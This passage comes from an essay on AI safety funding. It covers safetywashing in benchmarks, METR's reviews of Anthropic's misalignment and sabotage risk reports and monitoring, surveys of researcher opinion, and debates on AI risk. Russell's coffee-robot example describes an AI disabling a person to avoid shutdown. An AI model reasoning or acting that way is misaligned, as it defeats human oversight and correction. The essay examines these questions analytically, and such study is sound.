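2. They found the set of weights, *PC₁*, that best captured the differences between the models. Multiplying *B* by *PC₁* gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
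3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. For comparison, the correlation between pairs of ordinary capability tests averaged 67.5%. In every row below, a higher test score means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability (%) |
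|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4 |
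| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. It is hard to guess which ones from their subject alone. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both about morality, but more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, and somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests what a model does.

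Small technical choices can have the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, also depends on accuracy. In chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

These results mean that companies will probably improve truthfulness and moral judgement anyway while pursuing better products, so a safety donor has less reason to pay for that work, even if both are valuable. The money may be better spent on the problems whose tests had negative correlations, because those problems got worse as models improved. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that gave models random scores would also have a correlation close to zero.

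The study also compared different models, so it can't show that a particular safety method fails. Researchers can still use TruthfulQA to check whether a new training method makes the same model more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will keep to such limited uses once a test becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported scores on one part of a bias test as a sign of safety, although the test's creators meant that part only for comparison.

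Grants can encourage safetywashing too. A researcher who wants to improve reasoning may describe the project as safety research if safety funders have money. Open Philanthropy worried about this in 2017. Ren and colleagues want every new safety test's correlation with capability to be reported. Experts in the 2025 survey rated research on better evaluation methods highly, with unusually close agreement. The ARM Fund says it is wary of paying for work that could make a dangerous system look safe and leave people complacent.

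### When safety research speeds up capabilities

A more serious worry is that safety research could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful and easier to sell, and its developer can spend the extra revenue on building a more powerful model. Training on human preferences, which began partly as an approach to alignment, helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

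Even research meant only to give warning could have this effect. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues feared that learning to predict new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help companies produce them sooner. With a formula that predicts when a larger model will learn to plan a cyberattack, its developer might also work out how much computing power to buy.

One reply is that companies would soon have made most of these discoveries anyway, because they had strong commercial reasons to. That may be true, but it weakens the case for the grant as well as the complaint against it. If a company would have found the method a few months later, the donor only slightly accelerated AI development and improved safety.

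A better reply is that research can speed up both safety and capability and still help, as long as it speeds up safety more. Suppose a project cuts a year from the time needed to learn how to control advanced AI, but makes that AI arrive four months sooner. The world is then eight months better prepared. If the project instead makes the AI arrive 18 months sooner, the world is six months less prepared. Ren and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask for research that improves safety *relative to* capability.

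Funders can't measure these gains and losses in months, but they can avoid the worst cases. Removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model, or making its safeguards harder to get round, has little effect on its general ability. Work that makes an agent better at long tasks is much riskier, even if the applicant calls it reliability research. Funders can also ask researchers to share some results privately with people who work on safeguards, although this makes the results harder for others to check.

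### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If safety research is working, it should be one reason current AI systems are safe. Anthropic's reports on its own models let outsiders examine this. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons are that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds.

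In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the evaluator METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

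METR's review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but removed nothing. METR also has a financial connection to the company through Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, who funded the 2025 grant round that recommended $548,000 for METR. Little in the reviewers' criticism suggests that this made them lenient.

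Their conclusion doesn't show that alignment training fails, because a weak model may be safe whether or not its training worked. But safety that comes from weakness won't last if the models keep improving. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities.

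That reassurance is already weakening. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI could automate research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the company's February report. It found that Anthropic's evidence, which relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low.

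Even when researchers find a good safeguard, a company has to be willing to pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a public exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei listed measures that had cost Anthropic business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The biological safeguards show that a company will sometimes adopt an expensive protection, but a donor can't count on this when a rival is close behind.

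### What would show that funding worked

The easiest effect of funding to show is that it has brought people into the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford had started as a side project. The programme's first group had five fellows. Now called MATS, it trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

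MATS's record is impressive, but it accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people that able and determined might have found safety jobs without it. A fairer test would compare the last applicants it accepted with the first ones it rejected. If 80% of the accepted group and 70% of the rejected group were working in safety five years later, the programme would deserve credit for about 10 percentage points rather than 80.

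Papers are weaker evidence than careers, since some researchers, like several recipients of the 2015 grants, would have done similar work anyway. To show that a research grant reduced risk, a funder would need evidence on three points:

- The method makes models safer than equally capable models that don't use it, and other researchers can reproduce the result.
- Companies use the method in their most capable systems, and would not have developed it as soon by themselves.
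- Outside evaluators find that those systems would be safe even if they were capable enough to do great damage.

Endorsements of AI control from DeepMind and government researchers are some evidence on the second point, though they don't show that anyone uses it. METR's reviews address the third, and their findings so far are discouraging. Companies can also redact what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its AI research, so donors might find it hard to confirm even good results. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker likewise said that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe.

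Funders could collect better evidence without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Lightcone Commons asks its evaluators to rank more projects than they expect to have money for, so the ranking shows which projects narrowly won funding and which narrowly missed it. In a few years, someone could check how many of the rejected projects went ahead anyway, and whether any AI company uses what the funded ones produced.

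## What surveys of researchers and other groups show

Nobody can yet measure how much safety research reduces the danger, so people on all sides of the dispute appeal to expert opinion. Supporters of more funding cite surveys in which most AI researchers want safety research to be a higher priority. Critics cite a survey in which hardly any researchers name human extinction as their main worry.

### Should safety research have a higher priority?

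Survey teams have asked AI researchers much the same question about priorities four times. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report the first round, from 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to its priority at the time. The options were much less, less, about the same, more and much more.

The question defined safety research as any AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing risks, "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". Making a model more reliable just by making it more capable therefore did not count. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the four examples that respondents saw: making algorithms easier to interpret for the sake of safety, studying long-term existential risks, proving mathematically that AI systems meet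 their specifications, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits.

| Fieldwork | People invited | Replies | Response rate (%) | Want a higher priority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21 | 47–49 |
| September–October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17 | 68 |
| June–August 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 | 17 | 69 |
| October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15 | 70 |

The 2019 figures come from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Baobao Zhang and co-authors, and the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In 2023, each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,329 answered this one.

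About half the respondents to the 2016 survey wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, though the exact figure appears as 47%, 48% or 49% in different places. The 2017 paper gives 48% in its text, but the answers in its table (35% "more" and 12% "much more") add up to 47%, probably because of rounding. When AI Impacts recounted the 2016 answers for comparison with 2022, "much more" came to 14%, which makes the total 49%. The recount may have included slightly different replies.

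Support also became stronger between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents answering "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while the share answering "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The share answering "more" was 35% in both years. In 2022, 11% wanted safety research to have a lower priority.

Much of this rise may have happened by 2019. Zhang and co-authors asked a shorter question, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", and defined AI safety differently, focusing on making systems robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators. They warned that the new definition might explain some of the increase since 2016. But AI Impacts used the 2016 wording again in 2022 and got almost the same result as Zhang and co-authors, so a change of wording can't explain the whole increase.

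The 2022 survey closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the October 2023 survey, researchers had also seen GPT-4 and the open letters about a pause and extinction. Their combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose by only one percentage point. Researchers evidently could support safety research without expecting such machines soon, and few others came to support it as the forecast moved closer.

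In 2023 Grace and colleagues also tested whether the definition of safety research affected the answers, by showing some respondents a fifth example, measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other respondents. This is a weak test, because the other four examples stayed the same. None of the four surveys used a narrow definition that covered only the prevention of catastrophe, so they do not show how many researchers would support a higher priority for that work alone.

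The question's baseline also changed between surveys. Donors were spending several times as much on AI safety in 2022 as in 2016, so a researcher who answered "more" in both years was asking for a higher total the second time. The survey did not tell respondents how much anyone was spending or ask them what society should give up to pay for an increase.

The 2023 survey seems to be the most recent round. The AI Impacts blog published a new explanation of the survey's methods in October 2025, but it still concerned the 2023 round. The 70% figure therefore predates the growth in donations to more than $1 billion a year and most of the recent progress in AI.

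### Who replied

Between 79% and 85% of the people invited to each survey did not respond. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate support for safety research.

In 2016 the team compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less experience, and 5% of them were women, compared with 10% of the others. The team considered these differences small. Korzekwa and co-authors report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that most groups responded at similar rates. The 2023 invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered $50, which should have attracted some people with no special interest in AI risk. The 2022 questionnaire, by contrast, displayed MIRI's logo, and the team had no good way to measure whether this affected who took part.

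Checks on age, region or citations can't show whether non-respondents had different opinions, but it is possible to calculate how different they would have to be to change the result. If 15% of researchers replied and 70% of those wanted a higher priority for safety research, overall support would fall below half only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents agreed. A gap of 24 points between two groups with similar careers is possible but large, so the finding that most AI researchers wanted a higher priority is fairly secure, although the exact figure is not.

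Some of the surveys had sponsors with a position in the dispute. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2019 one. The wording of the priority question looks neutral, but sponsors can influence which subjects a survey covers.

### Support for safety research is not support for everything called safety

Respondents to the same surveys saw a summary of Russell's argument that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal, and then answered separate questions about alignment. The table gives the share who held each view.

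| View | 2016 (%) | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is a very important problem or among the most important in AI | 39 | 58 | 54 |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33 | 57 | 57 |
| It is more valuable to work on today than other problems | 8 | 27 | – |
| It is less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63 | 40 | – |

Researchers' opinions moved a long way towards Russell's in six years. Even so, in 2022 those who considered alignment less valuable to work on than other AI problems outnumbered those who considered it more valuable, although 69% wanted a higher priority for safety research. Some researchers may have wanted work on other parts of safety, such as robustness or policy. Others may have thought that the rest of AI research was even more useful.

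Respondents in 2023 also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current pace and 38% faster. Even if everyone who favoured a slower pace also wanted more safety research, at least another 35% of respondents must have wanted more safety research without a slowdown. The surveys therefore support the 2015 open letter much more than they support MIRI's treaty.

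Fifty-five percent of the respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can hold this view and still want more work on AI safety.

### One greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues, of University College London, invited 99,516 researchers to take a survey, choosing them at random from people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 with no payment for taking part, and the results were published in March 2026. Of the 7,595 people who started the survey, 5,318 finished. The final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.

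One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and 3,718 of them wrote something. The researchers sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories. The table shows some of them.

| Category | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
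| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6 |
| No worry at all | 1.4 |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0 |

The 3% depends partly on how the researchers drew the categories. They counted an answer such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but they counted a worry about giving AI important decisions without knowing whether it shares people's interests as alignment and control. Existential risk, alignment, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and loss of agency add up to 12%, about as large as the biggest single category, malicious use. The true combined share could be lower, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories.

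Grouping the other answers in the same way also raises the count for everyday worries. Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Some explicitly rejected the idea of a rogue machine, including one who was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people would use much less capable systems. Under any reasonable grouping, most researchers were more worried about how people use AI than about how it might act by itself.

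Respondents' main worries varied with their views on AGI. About half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who did not think AGI was inevitable were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). But those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not reliably make researchers cautious.

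### How 70% and 3% can both be true

The question about priorities is about a change from the present, while the question about the greatest worry records only the top item on each person's list. Suppose a researcher would divide every $100 that society spends on AI's dangers as follows:

- $40 on fraud and disinformation
- $30 on lost jobs
- $25 on bias and privacy
- $5 on extinction

If society now spends only $1 of the $100 on extinction, this researcher wants five times as much, but still puts extinction last on the list and would name fraud as the greatest worry. If every researcher were like this, all of them would want more research on extinction even though none would name it as their main worry.

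The priority question also defined safety research so broadly that someone worried about fraud or bias could answer "more" without giving extinction a thought.

The surveys reached different people, but this is probably not the main reason for the contrast. Many researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also worried about nearer problems. In that survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion.

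If the samples represent the same population, at least 67% of AI researchers want safety research prioritised more but worry most about something other than existential risk. Campaigners therefore claim too much if they cite the 70% as support for research on extinction, as do critics who cite the 3% as evidence that researchers oppose it.

### The argument over forecasting surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that it treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and asked them to put a probability on human extinction instead of letting them say what concerned them. They argue that this hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey.

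The survey's results support part of this criticism. Grace and colleagues used two questions to estimate when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and both should have produced the same date. The combined answer was 17 years away when they asked respondents for the year, and 34 years away when they gave respondents particular years and asked for probabilities.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's failure to control AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates'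 answers to a question about existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million between two wordings. They say forecasts by AI researchers are not a reliable guide to the truth, though they think these researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

This criticism applies much less to the question about priorities, which asked for an opinion about what society should do, not a prediction. The answers also don't seem to depend on a high estimate of the danger. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, but only 11% wanted safety research to have a lower priority.

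O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their survey. People interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Respondents may have understood the same terms differently, and the survey did not define "AGI" or "open source". It was available only in English, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, although companies do much of the research on the most capable systems.

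They also recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A ranking of worries can't justify that recommendation, since a danger may deserve research even if few people put it first. The fieldwork took place two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and researchers might answer differently now.

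### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are far more positive about AI than the public. In the University College London survey, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among British adults in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. But given a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

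Researchers can be both optimistic and concerned about AI, and those who expect a great deal from it have an extra reason to want it to work safely. O’Donovan and colleagues describe a study by Bao and co-authors of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public held that combination of views. The share who were simply positive was 21% among the scientists and 4% among the public.

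In 2019, Zhang and co-authors asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, and compared the answers with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Researchers rated making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values as significantly less important than the public did. They rated preventing failures of critical AI systems and bias in criminal justice as slightly more important. Both groups put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving vehicles among their top five problems.

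These comparisons don't support the idea that experts fear AI while the public is indifferent. They don't show the reverse either, because members of the public and machine-learning researchers may understand the word "aligned" very differently.

### Tool or agent

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed with each of seven statements and the average rating in each profession.

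| Statement | Agree (%) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
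| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Although 77% agreed with that statement (the paper's abstract says 78%), 43% thought people generally overstated the same risks, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still expect professionals to take it seriously, as most engineers do with rare accidents.

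Field found that certain answers tended to go together, and describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that they can switch it off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. They usually want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" want more caution and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

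This helps explain why the two sides often misunderstand each other. An argument about an AI system resisting shutdown sounds absurd to someone picturing a spreadsheet. But the evidence for two separate camps is limited. Field included fairly weak links between beliefs (correlations of 0.25 and above), so many respondents must have held a mixture of views. The sample also contained at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

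### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. One example is self-preservation, which Bostrom thought useful for almost any goal.

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Respondents were more familiar with the alignment problem, which 47% knew well or fairly well.

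Respondents who knew less about AI safety ideas were also less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The same data would also fit if low concern caused the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to read about it. Working in safety could also explain both familiarity and concern, because safety researchers have to learn the vocabulary and probably chose the field because they were already worried.

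The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. And people can accept an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, although far fewer knew the term for the theory that predicts it.

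A correlation does not establish Field's conclusion, and a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue the reverse. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so the sceptic could say, with no more proof, that their fear came from not knowing how AI works.

An experiment in the same survey tested more directly whether unfamiliarity causes low concern. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic account of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the first three texts should have made people more worried than the magazine article did. Concern rose slightly, but the results were too weak to show that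 reading any of the texts had an effect.

This result is inconclusive. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short extract is also a poor substitute for months of study. A better test would offer a safety course to a large group of researchers, choose participants by lottery, and compare everyone's opinions a year later.

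### What safety specialists would fund

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5% and an average of 14%.

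Neither safety researchers' nor AI researchers' average estimate of the risk is neutral, because people's views on the risk affect which field they join. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent one, so a high average among safety researchers is unsurprising. Someone convinced that AI will probably kill everyone is also unlikely to want a job building it, which tends to lower the average among AI researchers.

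The specialists' views on funding are more informative, since they already agree that the problem matters. From a list of 14 areas, each specialist could choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. If everyone had chosen three areas and the choices had been spread evenly, about 21% would have chosen each area.

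Like the question behind the 70%, this one was about additional resources, and technical research already receives a large share of the field's money. The result therefore does not mean that 85% of the specialists thought technical research unimportant. Attendees also broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than funding, and someone who thinks good researchers are scarce may see little point in offering more grants.

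Respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into particular dangers. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on the danger of a person or small group using AI to seize permanent power. Respondents as a whole leaned very slightly towards less work on the danger of misaligned AI taking over by itself. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later tended to want less.

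One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had then recommended reading that called for more work on AI-assisted seizures of power. The critic thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, so presenting their answers as the view of the field's leaders mainly drew more attention to views that were already prominent. An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested, since many attendees had probably answered before they read the material and some had long held these opinions. Another reader named five schools of thought that the survey should have covered, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these had been decently represented.

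The critic also found the question about effort ambiguous. Some attendees may have asked for more work on every danger, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more work on one danger meant less on another. Someone who assumed a fixed budget could have voted for less work on misaligned AI, even while considering it the greatest danger, because they thought enough people were already working on it.

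## Whether debate changes minds

Surveys of opinion on AI risk don't show whether an argument could change people's minds. Debate organisers and researchers have tested this with public audiences and with forecasters who argued for months, and most people finished close to where they started. If people disagreed mainly because they had not heard the other side, a good debate should have brought them closer together.

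### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, so machines will not have one unless somebody builds it in. Russell, Bengio and others replied online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

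Russell answered with a small mathematical example. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of being switched off is *p*:

- Leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average.
- Pressing the button is worth 1.

Pressing the button is better however small *p* is, and the robot needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to do it.

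LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty, *c*, for harming the person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the person alone if *c* is larger than *p*. He added that people could change the machine's goals when problems appeared, attack it physically, or build a second machine designed only to stop it.

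Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many such penalties to list and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before anyone has finished the list. Russell wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and therefore avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear.

The two sides also drew opposite lessons from the same facts. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after bad effects emerged. Russell thought this proved that a company could give the wrong goal to a system with power over billions of people. LeCun thought it showed that people notice such mistakes and correct them. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people could still correct such a mistake in a system much more capable than humans.

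Bengio, acting as mediator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts disagreements about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The difference Bengio suggested concerns a moral premise, which no evidence about machines could settle.

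By the end, LeCun had listed several points he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict every effect of a set of goals and that people must therefore be able to change them. The exchange made the disagreement clearer, but *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind. LeCun later developed his position into a proposal for "objective-driven" AI. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a statement of the idea, which says that such a system must obey its guardrails "by construction".

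In 2019 Bengio thought machines that could defeat human attempts to control them were probably not coming soon, but by June 2023 he was arguing in public that AI posed an existential threat. He had shortened his timelines after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, so events seem to have influenced him more than the debate did.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a live audience on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. According to a comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Mitchell called the danger "ungrounded speculation" and pointed to earlier fears that had proved exaggerated.

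Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% changed their opinion, while the website Global Nerdy put the opponents' gain at 4%. The opponents therefore won under the series' rules, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still supported the motion.

These figures show only the net change, so more people may have switched. If 13% of the audience had moved to the opponents and 10% the other way, the vote would also have shifted by three points. The motion was also vague. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 1% could vote on opposite sides because one considers 1% a threat and the other does not.

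### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

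Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the audience's views before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were, and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

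Eighty-nine people completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) | Average change (points) |
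|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

This audience differed from the general public, and even more from AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. People who spend a weekday evening listening to an argument that everyone will die are probably already worried, or at least willing to listen.

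The study had no control group. The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so something about the evening, rather than outside news, probably caused the change. But Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the audience's wish to agree with a speaker they had just met. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. A second audience that heard a sceptic for the same length of time would have helped. If newcomers there had moved 12 points the other way, that would suggest newcomers tend to believe whoever is speaking.

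The link between familiarity and changed estimates is also uncertain. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimate. People rated their earlier familiarity after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might have realised how little they knew before. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

### The persuasion tournament

An hour may be too short to change the mind of someone who has thought about a subject for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 participants four months, from June to October 2022. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

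The AI experts' median forecast was a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce a consensus but did not. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) called it puzzling that rational people with a reason to persuade each other had exchanged millions of words without converging.

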